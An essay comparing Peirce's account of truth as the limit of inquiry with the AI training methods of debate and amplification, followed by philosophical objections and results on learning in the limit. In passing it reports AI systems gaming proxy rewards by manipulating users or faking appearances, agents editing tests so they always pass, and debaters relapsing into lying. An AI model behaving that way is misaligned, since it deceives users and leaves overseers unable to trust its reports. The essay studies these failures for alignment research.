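# Truth as the limit of inquiry, and what AI debate and amplification converge on

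## Peirce's idea of truth and two ways of training an AI to answer questions

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods of training an AI system to answer questions whose answers people cannot check. Researchers at OpenAI described both in 2018 papers. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and consulting copies of the AI system on them, and the system then learns to give the answers that the person reached with its help. Neither method requires anyone to know the right answer in advance. Each treats as right whatever answer its process of questioning settles on. This resembles the account of truth that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published in 1878, which held that the true opinion on a question is the one that inquiry would finally settle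 on.

### The training problem

To train a machine-learning system, developers need a signal that rates each of its attempts or shows a better one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs or judge whether a car drove well. But no single person can set a country's economic policy or run the security of a huge computer network well enough to provide an example, or understand enough of either task to grade someone else's attempt. Developers could use the economy's later growth as a signal, but a system would learn very slowly from results that take years to arrive.

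Developers want a question-answering system to give true answers, but nobody can compute whether an answer is true when the question is beyond human reach. They can compute a proxy, such as whether the user was satisfied. Christiano and colleagues warn that if a system optimises a proxy hard enough, the proxy will stop tracking the original goal, an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). If developers reward reported satisfaction instead of long-term benefit to society, the system may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

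This gap is still open eight years later. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) credit much of the recent progress in AI to rewards that a machine can verify, such as numerical solutions, formally checkable proofs and test cases for code. Such rewards are harder to design for broader tasks. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent's instructions will leave many requirements unstated, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper directly. Machine-checked tasks have problems too, because AI systems in slightly misconfigured software environments often cheat by editing the tests so that they always pass.

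### Peirce's formula

Peirce had a similar difficulty with the word "truth". Nobody can compare a belief directly with the bare facts, so defining truth as agreement with the facts leaves an inquirer with nothing to do. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce (1878) asked what having a true belief amounts to in practice, and answered that by the truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light. One astronomer measures it from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a third by a laboratory method. Their figures may disagree at first, but they converge as each astronomer refines the method.

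The settled opinion, in this sense, is the belief that inquiry would end in and that further inquiry would not overturn. The "would" matters. Peirce allowed that people might hold a wrong opinion unanimously for as long as the human race lasts, and he denied that this would make it true, because inquiry carried far enough would still have led elsewhere. (Interpreters disagree about how literally to take "fated".)

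### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the observation that a person may miss the flaw in an answer even when the answer comes with an explanation. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also have a flaw that needs pointing out, so the paper proposes a debate. Two systems are given a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to maximise its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening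 after Alice's objection would have picked the wrong winner. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter in any particular setting. After training, the debate is no longer needed, because the opening answer is enough.

Amplification, unlike debate, has no opponent. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human expert and a system that answers at random. The expert takes a question, puts sub-questions to copies of the system, and uses their replies to work out an answer. The system then trains on the original questions and the expert's answers. At first the copies are useless, so the expert can answer only questions that need no help, and the system learns to answer those. The expert can then use the system for the easier sub-questions and answer slightly harder questions correctly, which the system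 learns next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers with access to M.

Suppose the expert can add only two numbers at a time. After one round, the system can add pairs. After the next, it can add four numbers, because the expert asks it for two sums of two and adds the results. After a third round it can add eight, though the expert never adds more than two numbers at once. Addition is easy to split up this way, but harder questions may not be. The hypothesis that people can split hard questions in general into pieces small enough to judge is called factored cognition. The experiments of Christiano and colleagues did not test it, because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of a person. They also point out that the loop contains no outside measure of a good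 answer, so the standard depends on how the expert chooses to combine the parts.

### Equilibria, fixed points and convergence

The claims about where these two methods end up use a few terms from game theory and mathematics. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors played for a coin is zero-sum, and so is debate, since one side wins when the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance. Every move does equally well against such a player, so switching gains nothing. If one player favours rock, the other can gain by playing more paper.

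Suppose a debate consists only of opening answers. Two debaters each name one of three destinations at the same moment, and the judge gives the win to whichever she ranks higher, or declares a draw if they name the same one. Say she ranks Alaska above Bali and Bali above Norway. A debater who names Alaska draws if the opponent also names it and wins otherwise. Naming Alaska is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both debaters to name it. Alaska is then the equilibrium answer, the one given when both sides play optimally before a given judge. If both debaters also believe that Alaska is the best choice, they are in an honest equilibrium, in which each gives and defends the answer it believes true.

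Alaska need not be the best choice to be the equilibrium answer in this game. If the judge ranks Bali first because she has forgotten that her passport has expired, the equilibrium answer becomes Bali, even if both debaters know about the passport. A full debate has further turns so that the debaters can bring up such facts.

A fixed point of a procedure is an input that the procedure returns unchanged. For example, the rule "halve the number and add one" has the fixed point 2, and applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Repeating a rule does not always lead to a fixed point. The rule "subtract the number from one" has the fixed point ½, but starting from 0 it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A rule can also have more than one fixed point, and under the rule "leave the number alone" every number is one.

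A fixed point of amplification is a whole set of answers. A person who consults a system that gives exactly these answers will give the same answers back, so further training changes nothing. For the expert who adds pairs, the correct sums form such a set. But if this expert firmly believes that 7 + 8 = 16, then 3 + 4 + 5 + 3, split into 3 + 4 and 5 + 3, also comes to 16, and further training preserves the mistake.

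A process converges when its successive results get ever closer to one value. Peirce compared the progress of science to the calculation of π, where each further decimal place makes the error smaller but no finite string of digits is exactly right. *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (Legg, 2014) traces his account of truth to this mathematical notion of a limit. A yes-or-no answer can't approach a value gradually, so it converges only if it stops changing after some point, and the people asking may have no way to tell that the point has passed.

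Debate has to converge in two ways. Across many games, training has to bring the debaters to their equilibrium. Within a single debate, Irving and colleagues require that by the last statement, further argument would no longer change the judge's opinion. If every new statement still reverses it, the method is failing. Experimenters can detect this by asking the judge for her opinion at several points during the debate.

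### The comparison

Irving et al. and Christiano et al. argue from complexity theory and the success of programs that learn by playing against themselves, not from Peirce. The pairings in the table are this report's own.

| Peirce's inquiry | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Inquirers | Two debaters | A human and the copies the human consults |
| Experience | The judge's verdicts | The human's way of splitting questions and combining answers |
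| Unlimited time | A bounded number of statements | A bounded number of training rounds |
| Settled opinion | Equilibrium answer | Fixed point |

In a related proposal, *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose that a machine searching for truth should look for positions that nobody can coherently challenge. They imagine the search running without limits on time or computing power. They acknowledge that this is a procedure for seeking truth, not a definition of it. Truth seems to be a relation between a claim and what the claim is about, not just the absence of a successful challenge.

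Some rows of the table fit better than others. Peirce's inquirers are trying to settle a real doubt, while debaters are trying to win. In the same essay, Peirce complained of philosophers who took up a position because it looked strong and then attacked the others from it. He said that for one of them, the medieval logician Abelard, truth was merely his own stronghold. Irving and colleagues make the opposite bet, that trying to win will bring out the truth as long as lies are harder to defend.

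The row on experience is the weakest. Peirce answered the objection that he had made reality depend on opinion by saying that the final opinion does not depend on what any finite number of people happen to think. But an equilibrium answer in debate depends on what one judge thinks, as the forgotten passport example shows, and the fixed point of amplification likewise depends on one expert's habits. The judge can stand in for experience only to the extent that her verdicts respond to the facts.

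### Three questions

The phrase "it converges on the truth" combines three separate questions: whether there is exactly one end state, whether the process can reach it, and whether the answer found there is true.

On existence and uniqueness, Irving and colleagues hope that debaters try to tell the truth in *all* Nash equilibria of the game, because training might otherwise settle into a dishonest one. Amplification has a similar weakness. If the human just passes each question on to the system and copies out the reply, every possible set of answers is a fixed point. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) uses the name HCH for the ideal case in which a person can consult a perfect imitation of himself, who can consult another, and so on without end. When a reader asked about strange fixed points, he conceded that HCH has a whole class of solutions if the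 chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad ones takes work.

Training can also fail to reach an end state that exists. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who always choose the move that beats the opponent's last one will cycle through the moves and never settle into the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters might do the same. Both might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one might then go back to lying and win for a while. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters already know the judge's standards. A debater who hasn't learned those standards may never find the winning argument for the correct answer, even though one exists.

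Most of the theory takes truth as given. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed verdict, 0 or 1, on any question simple enough to put to it. In the model of Lechner and colleagues, the judge's rule determines which answers count as correct, so a verdict can be wrong only by departing from that rule. They show that even a small number of such wrong verdicts can cause a large number of wrong answers. But a human judge can also apply her rule perfectly and still be wrong because the rule itself is mistaken, like the expert for whom 7 and 8 make 16.

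## Peirce's account of truth and the objection from lost facts

If truth is Peirce's settled opinion, a judge who applies her own rule perfectly is still wrong if inquiry, carried far enough, would have gone against her. But Peirce himself pointed out that some facts leave no trace. A certain beach had a definite number of grains of sand on it at noon yesterday, but nobody counted them, and no amount of later inquiry seems likely to recover the number. If truth is what inquiry would settle on, there seems to be no truth about that number. How serious this objection is depends on what Peirce meant his formula to do, and his view of that changed during his life.

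### From "fated" to "would"

Peirce distinguished three grades of clarity about an idea, which Legg illustrates with Peirce's example of hardness. At the first grade, people can pick out hard things. At the second, they can give a dictionary definition, such as "able to resist pressure". At the third, they know what to expect of hard things, such as that a lunch put on a hard table will not fall through it. The dictionary definition of "true" is that a belief corresponds with its object, which Peirce accepted but thought incomplete. His account of truth as the settled opinion belongs to the third grade.

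In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce reached the third grade of clearness through the idea of reality. He defined the real as whatever is the way it is regardless of what anyone thinks about it, and held that real things affect us by causing beliefs. He therefore needed a way to tell beliefs in real things from beliefs in fictions, and he used the eventual agreement of investigators. Lane (2020), in *Truth as Representation, Not Will*, concludes that the 1878 formula served to clarify the word "real", and that Peirce began to treat it as the practical meaning of "true" only around 1905.

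Peirce explained in a note that by "fated" he meant only what is sure to happen and cannot be avoided, as in "We are all fated to die." But it is not sure that investigators will reach agreement, or that there will always be investigators. Bertrand Russell objected that the last man on earth will be busy keeping warm and finding food, so his opinions will probably be no wiser than ours. Legg replies that the "end" of inquiry is its aim, not its last day. Peirce's account also requires only that each question be answered on some day, which does not imply that there is a day on which every question has been answered.

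In his later writings Peirce stated the formula as a conditional, and Klemick's *Of Hopes and Hinges* collects the passages. In a 1901 dictionary entry, Peirce wrote that the truth of "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" consists in the fact that the conclusion will force itself on us more strongly the further we push our studies, "or would do so, if study were to go on forever". In 1908 he said that truth consists in the satisfaction that people would ultimately find if they pushed inquiry as far as it can go.

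Peirce's move from "will" to "would" changed more than the wording, because the later account needs real facts about what would happen. The 1878 essay already used "would" in places, but it also held that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is not a question of fact. Peirce thought that whether a diamond is hard if nobody ever presses it was mostly a question of how to arrange our words. If he was right, there is also no fact about what people would have concluded from an inquiry that nobody carries out, and the settled opinion on a neglected question is a matter of phrasing too. He took back his remarks on the diamond in 1905. The 2021 article *What Convergence?* includes a critique of one attempt to reconcile the "will" and "would" versions.

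### Three readings

Klemick states the formula as follows and labels it (T):

(T) If a hypothesis is true, then people who inquired into it long enough and well enough would believe it.

The converse of (T) is that if people who inquired long enough and well enough would believe a hypothesis, then it is true. (T) fails if there is a truth that inquiry would never reach, and the converse fails if there is a mistake that inquiry would never correct. Someone who wants to define truth by inquiry needs both (T) and its converse.

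Klemick thinks Peirce did intend the settled opinion as a definition of truth, but finds that definition unacceptable. In the dictionary entry, Peirce was openly defining what truth consists in. In 1905 he wrote that if opinion on a question would swing back and forth forever, however favourable the circumstances, then the question has no true answer. Most interpreters disagree with Klemick, as he admits, because Peirce placed definitions at the second grade of clarity and the settled opinion at the third. Klemick replies that for Peirce the practical expectations that follow from a claim are its whole meaning, so a complete statement of them leaves nothing for a definition to add. Lane takes a middle position. On his reading, a true belief has two aspects: it represents reality, and investigation would permanently settle it.

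Misak, in *Truth and the End of Inquiry*, distinguishes defining truth from spelling out the consequences of a statement's being true, and takes Peirce to be doing the latter. A doctor who says it is true that a certain drug lowers blood pressure commits herself to expecting that further trials will support her claim, to giving reasons to anyone who doubts it, and to taking it back if the trials go the other way. These commitments don't explain what makes the drug work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Misak describes true beliefs as those that would withstand doubt if we inquired as far as we fruitfully could. Klemick finds a similar view in Christopher Hookway's work of 2000, where (T) is not even a necessary condition of truth. Heney (2022), in *Truth, pragmatic theory of*, thinks pragmatist theories of truth are united by this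 method rather than by a shared doctrine.

Hookway later argued, as Legg reports, that Peirce deliberately gave up talk of fate and came to treat convergence as a "regulative hope". "Regulative" is Kant's word for an assumption that guides inquiry but isn't meant to describe the world. Peirce compared this to whist. A player with three cards left can save the trick she needs only if the other cards lie in a certain way, so she plays as if they do, though she has no evidence for it. An inquirer likewise acts as if the question has an answer that inquiry can find, because otherwise there is no point in inquiring. Peirce did not treat this need as evidence that such an answer exists. He said he might need $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written, but he had never found that this need affected his balance.

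People can hold more than one of these views at once. In a 1908 letter to Lady Welby, Peirce said he did not claim it was infallibly true that there is any belief a person would reach by inquiring far enough, only that such a belief "alone is what I call Truth". He defines truth here without promising that there are any truths, and Klemick reads him this way overall.

It is not obvious that hope alone can justify action. Klemick imagines a lottery with ten one-dollar tickets and a million-dollar prize. Someone who has bought a ticket can reasonably hope to win, but should not put a deposit on a mansion before the draw. Spending the winnings early does nothing to improve the odds. Inquiry, he argues, is more like Peirce's example of a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined. The general cannot succeed unless he plans as if success is possible, and the stakes are high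 enough to justify doing so even without evidence that the plan will work.

### Putnam's ideal conditions

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a close relative of Peirce's view in 1981. On his account, usually called idealised rational acceptability, a statement is true if people in ideal conditions for judging it would be justified in accepting it. He wanted truth to be independent of what anyone can justify here and now, without making it independent of all justification. (He did not like the comparison with Peirce, and said that his admiration for the classical pragmatists did not extend to their theories of truth.)

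Putnam gave up the view in the mid-1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pragmatic theories attributes this partly to a difficulty with the word "ideal". The ideal conditions for judging whether there is a chair in the next room presumably include good light, good eyesight and a short walk. To check that this list is right, we could compare what people in those conditions believe with how things are, seen from no human standpoint, but Putnam had built his position on denying that there is such a view. Or we could rely on our present theories of light and eyesight, but then "ideal" just means ideal as far as we can now tell, and the account is circular. Putnam moved to what he called natural realism, on which people perceive external things directly and true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs.

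The same difficulty applies to the words "well enough" in (T). If inquiring well enough means inquiring in whatever way leads to the truth, then (T) is trivially correct. If it means following the methods that scientists now approve, then (T) has content, but those methods may be flawed.

### Replies to the lost facts

Suppose the number of grains on the beach was in fact even. Since then the wind and tide have moved the sand, and no evidence of the number remains. However long people inquire, they will have no reason to believe it was even. By (T), it is not true that the number was even. If it was odd, the same reasoning shows that it is not true that it was odd. Philosophers have used many similar cases, including how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945, how many cakes were on a tray at a party years ago, and how many dinosaurs ever lived.

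Peirce called these cases "buried secrets" in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. He answered that, for any given question with a clear meaning, it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation would not solve it if carried far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have said we could find out what the stars are made of. He later added that the philosopher Auguste Comte had chosen the chemistry of the stars as his example of something unknowable shortly before the spectroscope was invented. Legg defends Peirce's answer on the grounds that a person who declares something undiscoverable discourages others from trying, and may well be mistaken. J. J. C. Smart, who came up with one of the sneezing examples, replied that he knows enough science to be sure that some things can never be discovered.

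Comte's mistake gives Peirce less support than it seems to, because light from the stars was still reaching the earth and people lacked only the instrument to analyze it, whereas in the case of the sand the trace is missing. Klemick also points out that Peirce defends the wrong claim. Peirce argues that, for any particular question, we can't rule out finding an answer. To defend (T), he would have to give reason to believe that inquiry would recover the answer to every question, and a single lost number is enough to refute that.

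Peirce could also have said that there is no truth about the sand at all. Some of his remarks suggest this, such as one from 1885 that "an unknowable reality is nonsense". Legg makes a similar argument against Mark Johnston's "Enigmas", imaginary things that nobody could ever detect. Supposing that Enigmas exist gives us nothing to expect, so by Peirce's standard the supposition has no meaning. But grains of sand are different, because anyone can see them, and a large enough team could have made a fair attempt at counting them. It would be odd if the fact existed at noon and stopped existing when the wind got up.

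Hookway's chapter *Truth, Reality, and Convergence* (2006) adds a problem that would remain even if every trace survived. If truth consists in what inquiry would settle on, then whether an inch of rain fell on the morning of the Battle of Hastings depends on what evidence turns up in the future, when it ought to depend on the weather in southern England in 1066. Lane's two-aspect reading can answer this, because it lets the facts help explain why investigation tends towards one belief and not another. But if truth also involves representing the facts, it is hard to see why a belief about the sand could not represent them correctly too, whether or not anyone would ever settle on it. Lane counts at least three solutions that Peirce tried at different times, none of them clearly adequate.

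Andrew Howat tried in 2013 to keep (T) without treating it as a definition or claiming to know it. He borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that some propositions are like the hinges on which a door turns. A person cannot support a hinge proposition with reasons, because none of them would be more certain than the proposition, and she cannot doubt it without doubting nearly everything else she believes. Wittgenstein's example was the proposition that his name was Ludwig Wittgenstein. Howat suggests that (T) has this role for inquirers, since someone who doubted that inquiry would ever reach the truth would have no reason to start.

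Klemick has two main criticisms. The first is that Peirce derived (T) from the meaning of "true", so (T) did have rational support. Peirce thought inquirers must accept a different claim without evidence, that the question in front of them has a true answer, and he said in 1896 that they need not be very confident of it. People regularly work on questions that may have no answer, without harm. Klemick's second criticism is that hinges rest on people's psychological inability to doubt them, whereas Peirce wanted reasons. The sand example is also a problem for Howat. Many people think about such cases, decide that (T) is false, and go on trusting their tide tables, which they could not do if doubting (T) meant doubting everything else.

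Klemick concludes that inquirers can do without (T) and need only hope that inquiry can find some truths. Nobody could have evidence that it can't, because that evidence would itself have to be a truth that inquiry can find.

### Fitch's paradox

The sand is a counterexample only for someone who agrees that inquiry could never recover the number. Another objection, a short logical proof, doesn't depend on any such example. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, after the logician Alonzo Church had sent him a version in 1945 as an anonymous referee. It shows that if every truth can be known by someone, then every truth is in fact known by someone at some time. Hardly anyone who accepts that every truth can be known would accept that conclusion.

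The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the full proof. Here, K*p* means "someone at some time knows that *p*".

1. Assume that for every truth *p*, K*p* is possible.
2. Suppose that there is a truth *p* that nobody ever knows. Then "*p*, and not K*p*" is true.
3. The statement in quotation marks is itself a truth, so by step 1 it is possible for someone to know it.
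4. Imagine that someone does know it. A person who knows that two things are both the case knows each of them. So she knows that *p*, and she knows that nobody ever knows that *p*.
5. People can know only what is true. So nobody ever knows that *p*. But she knows it, which is a contradiction.
6. The contradiction came from logic and the meaning of "know" alone, so it is impossible for anyone to know "*p*, and not K*p*". This conflicts with step 3.
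7. So, given step 1, there is no truth that nobody ever knows. Every truth is one that somebody knows at some time.

For the sand, *p* could be "the number of grains was even". The problematic statement is then "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was". If anybody found this out, the second half would be false.

(T) is about belief after enough inquiry, while Fitch's principle is about possible knowledge. This difference does little to protect (T) from Fitch's proof, because several philosophers have constructed versions that replace knowledge with rational belief. Timothy Williamson thinks "paradox" is the wrong word for the proof, which he considers only an embarrassment to philosophers who overlooked a simple counterexample. Others find it strange that so short an argument could get from "people could know every truth" to "people do know every truth", and have looked for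 a mistake in it.

One response is to adopt intuitionistic logic, which many constructive mathematicians use. In this logic, showing that "not *p*" leads to a contradiction isn't enough to establish *p*, so step 7 no longer gives the conclusion that every truth is known by somebody. But the principle still implies that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then not *p*, and this leads to a contradiction in the sand example. Nobody ever knows that the number was even, so it wasn't even. Nobody ever knows that it wasn't even, so it is not the case that it wasn't even. Williamson showed that a defender of the principle can say in this logic that not every question gets an answer, but the defender can never give the sand, or anything else, as an example.

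Dorothy Edgington responds by separating the situation a person knows about from the situation that person is in. She would say that somebody in a possible situation where the grains were counted might know that in *our* situation the number was even and nobody ever found out. Williamson asks how this person's thoughts could be about our situation in particular. The person has no contact with it, and would refer to their own situation by using the word "actually".

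Neil Tennant limits the principle to statements that a person could know without contradiction. This excludes "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was". Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig complained that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant answered that philosophers often refine a principle by restricting it, and that Fitch's proof at most shows that logic alone can make a truth unknowable. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a truth can be unknowable because of its subject matter. He seems right about that, but a person could know "the number was even" without contradiction, so Tennant's principle covers it, and the lost facts remain a problem for him.

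### When inquiry would change the answer

Defenders of Peirce could reply that the truth is what people would have believed if they had been on the beach at noon yesterday with enough time and equipment. This seems to make the number of grains discoverable again, but it gives wrong answers elsewhere. Suppose nobody was watching the beach at noon. If inquirers had been there to investigate, somebody would have been watching, and they would have believed so. The revised account therefore makes it true that somebody was watching the beach when nobody was.

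Alvin Plantinga pressed a general form of this objection in 1982, and it applies whatever time or place we choose for the inquiry. The claim that nobody ever carries inquiry far enough may well be true. If it is, then by (T) people who did carry inquiry far enough would believe it. But if they had inquired well, they would know that they had carried inquiry far enough, and so would not believe the claim. So, if (T) holds, the claim is false and somebody at some time does carry inquiry far enough. It is hard to accept that a definition of truth could establish this without anybody looking at the world.

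The converse of (T) gives the same result more directly. People who carried inquiry far enough would believe that somebody had done so, and by the converse it follows that somebody has.

The general mistake, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy, is to explain how things are by how they would be under some condition, when the condition itself would change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitch published his proof to avoid a mistake of this kind in his own theory of value. The obvious repair is to limit Peirce's formula to questions whose answers do not depend on whether anyone inquires, such as the speed of light and most other questions in physics, but identifying those questions requires a notion of what the answer is apart from inquiry, which is what the definition was meant to supply.

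### Which reading a training target needs

All of these objections count against the definition, because a definition can't have exceptions. The commitment reading avoids the objection from lost facts. Nobody is in a position to assert that the number of grains was even, so nobody takes on a commitment they can't meet, and there can still be a fact about it. Fitch's statement can also be true on this reading, though anyone who asserted it would be committing themselves to evidence that would make it false. Plantinga's objection does apply, because a pessimist can sincerely assert that people will never carry inquiry far enough without expecting her claim to survive if they do. But an account of what speakers normally commit themselves to when they make claims can tolerate a few exceptions.

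The hope reading is safer still, because it concerns only the question someone is working on. It also gives an inquirer the least, since hoping that a question has an answer is no reason to think that her answer is right.

Developers who train an AI system by debate or amplification depend mainly on the converse of (T), because they need the answer their procedure settles on to be true. They can accept that the system never finds some truths, provided it does not claim to have found them. So lost facts are only an indirect problem for them. If two debaters must argue for "even" and "odd", the judge will still pick a winner, and training will reward one of the answers even though nobody counted. Developers therefore have to let debaters answer that nobody can tell, and the judge has to be willing to pick that answer.

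The definition would guarantee the converse, which developers want, but only for endless inquiry by people who can measure things. A debate with a fixed number of statements before one judge is not inquiry of that kind. A developer who simply defined the true answer as the equilibrium answer could not say that the judge who forgot her expired passport had picked the wrong holiday.

The commitment reading keeps that possibility open. On this reading, calling the system's answer true means expecting it to survive inquiry outside the training procedure, with other judges, more time and new measurements. Developers can check this, at least on a sample of questions. They also need a version of Peirce's hope, because training on a question means acting as if it has an answer that the procedure can reach. Like the whist player, they may have good practical reasons for acting this way and still be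 wrong.

None of the readings provides a reward signal. Richard Rorty argued that truth cannot be a goal of inquiry, because however long everyone has agreed on a belief, someone might still overturn it, and no experience marks when this has become impossible. Legg replies that people who expect to converge on an answer are more likely to make progress towards it. That may be a good reply for scientists, but a training run needs a reward at the end of each debate, and the reward has to come from the judge. The settled opinion can serve only as a standard for criticising her verdicts afterwards.

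## When inquiry converges: results on learning in the limit

In *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, Liszka (2019) traces Peirce's confidence that inquiry settles opinion to the law of large numbers. Suppose that 60% of the balls in an urn are white, and that someone who doesn't know this draws balls at random, putting each one back. The proportion of white balls in her sample will typically be off by about five percentage points after 100 draws, and by about half a point after 10,000. Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version of the law in 1713. Émile Borel proved a stronger version in 1909, which states that, with probability one, the sample proportion approaches the true proportion and stays close to it.

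Peirce thought that all reasoning from experience judges a whole by a sample. In one of his examples, a man says that a fire is about three miles away. Someone could check by laying a standard yard end to end along the ground, which should take about 5,280 layings. A hundred such measurements would cluster around one number, and a million would cluster more tightly. For a quantity, the settled opinion is the value that the measurements would approach if people went on making them without end. Peirce wrote in 1900 that someone who states the distance is trying to state this value.

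The law applies only if there is a fixed proportion to find. In a 1902 grant application, Peirce claimed that induction, if people persist in it, cannot end in a false conclusion, even in a universe run by a malign power. But it may never reach a conclusion. Suppose the draws come out as one black ball, then two white, four black, eight white, doubling each time. The proportion of white balls then swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Peirce conceded something like this in the passage about the fire, where he allowed that the clustering might begin to loosen after a billion trials, and called it "our hope" that there is a final value. Liszka argues that convergence is more than a hope, because it can be proved mathematically possible and science has settled many questions. That seems right about many questions, but an inquirer facing a new one still has to hope that the conditions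 of the proof hold.

### Quine's two objections

W. V. O. Quine made two objections to Peirce in 1960. First, a limit depends on the notion of "nearer than", which is defined for numbers but not for theories. Second, even endless evidence may not single out one theory as better or simpler than all its rivals.

Robert Almeder answered the first objection by saying that what approaches a limit is the probability that a proposition is correct, and a probability is a number. Liszka points out that Peirce refused to assign probabilities to hypotheses, because he took a probability to be a frequency, and a hypothesis is not true some percentage of the time. Liszka replies instead that the method of testing approximates to the truth, rather than a series of theories, so later tests can reject a whole line of theories without undermining Peirce's account. Liszka's reply works well for a proportion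 or a distance. It is less clear that it works for a theory, because scientists test a theory by its predictions and would need a fair sample of them, and Peirce himself denied that predictions are units that anyone can count. Misak gives up approximation and requires only that inquirers reach consensus, which Legg thinks is hard to reconcile with passages like Peirce's comparison with π.

Legg offers a definition of "nearer". If two theories are identical except that one contains an extra hypothesis, and this hypothesis successfully predicts something new, then that theory is nearer to the truth. She allows the better theory to make some false predictions as well. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should change noticeably in size during the year, which nobody could see at the time, and a growing number of astronomers accepted it anyway. (Telescopes later showed that Venus does change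 in apparent size, so the failure lay with the observers.)

Her definition lets scientists compare some pairs of theories, but theories that get nearer to the truth at every step may still not converge on it. The numbers 0.1, 0.11, 0.111, ... get nearer to 1 at every step, but their limit is one ninth. Another reply, *Quine and the limit assumption in Peirce's theory of truth* (1998), takes the missing definition from Quine's own theory of knowledge, so Quine would have to give up either that theory or his objection.

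Quine's second objection is harder to answer, because there are cases that fit it. Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that no amount of evidence about which abilities patients keep or lose after brain damage could distinguish some possible arrangements of the mind's modules. Jeffrey Bub then showed that a complete set of observations would reveal the arrangement, but only under restrictive assumptions about how modules connect. Ishida (2012), in *C.S. Peirce's Convergence Theory of Truth*, argues that Peirce's idea of convergence is more general than his critics assume and allows convergence on several things at once. This is harmless if the final theories state the same facts in different ways. If they contradict each other, Peirce's formula would make them all true, and he would have to say which part of each theory the formula covers.

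### Guesses that stop changing

Quine's first objection doesn't apply to questions with separate possible answers, such as yes and no, because convergence on them doesn't need a notion of distance. Putnam defined this kind of convergence in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965), long before he proposed his own account of truth. A computer has a decision procedure for a kind of question if it always stops and gives the right answer. Putnam relaxed this in two ways. The machine may change its answer any finite number of times, as long as its last answer is right, and there may be no way to tell which answer is the last. A method that meets these conditions settles the question in the limit. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the journal.

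The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no decision procedure answers this question for every program. But we can settle it in the limit by running the program, guessing "no" while it runs, and changing to "yes" if it halts.

| Steps run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess for a program that halts at step 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
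| Guess for a program that never halts | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The guess changes at most once and always ends up right. If the program halts, the inquirer knows the answer from then on. If it never halts, her guess is right from the first step, but she can never tell this from the run. After three steps the two programs in the table look the same, and a program that halts at step one billion looks the same for much longer. A mathematician can prove by other means that some programs never halt, but Turing's result implies that no procedure can supply such a proof for every program that never halts. Putnam remarks that even when we have reached the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

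The philosopher Kevin Kelly equates this with the problem David Hume raised about experience. Carnegie Mellon's *Computational Epistemology*, a page on Kelly's research, compares the claim that a program will never halt with the claim that bread will never cease to nourish. One more step or loaf could refute either claim, but no number of them can verify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. If she guesses "yes" until she sees a raven of another colour, she will settle on the right answer about the ravens she observes. A colleague who refuses to go beyond the evidence will never be wrong, but if all the ravens are black he will never answer the question.

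Inquiry can also settle questions that no single observation can decide. Suppose that either all but a finite number of swans are white, or all but a finite number are black. A hundred white swans and fifty black ones are compatible with both hypotheses, because either group could be the exceptions. An inquirer can still succeed by starting with one hypothesis and switching only when more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. After the last exception has been seen, the majority colour's share can only grow, so it eventually stays above 70%. In general, a method can settle which of several hypotheses is correct exactly when each hypothesis is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". For example, "all but a finite number are white" is equivalent to "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three", and so on.

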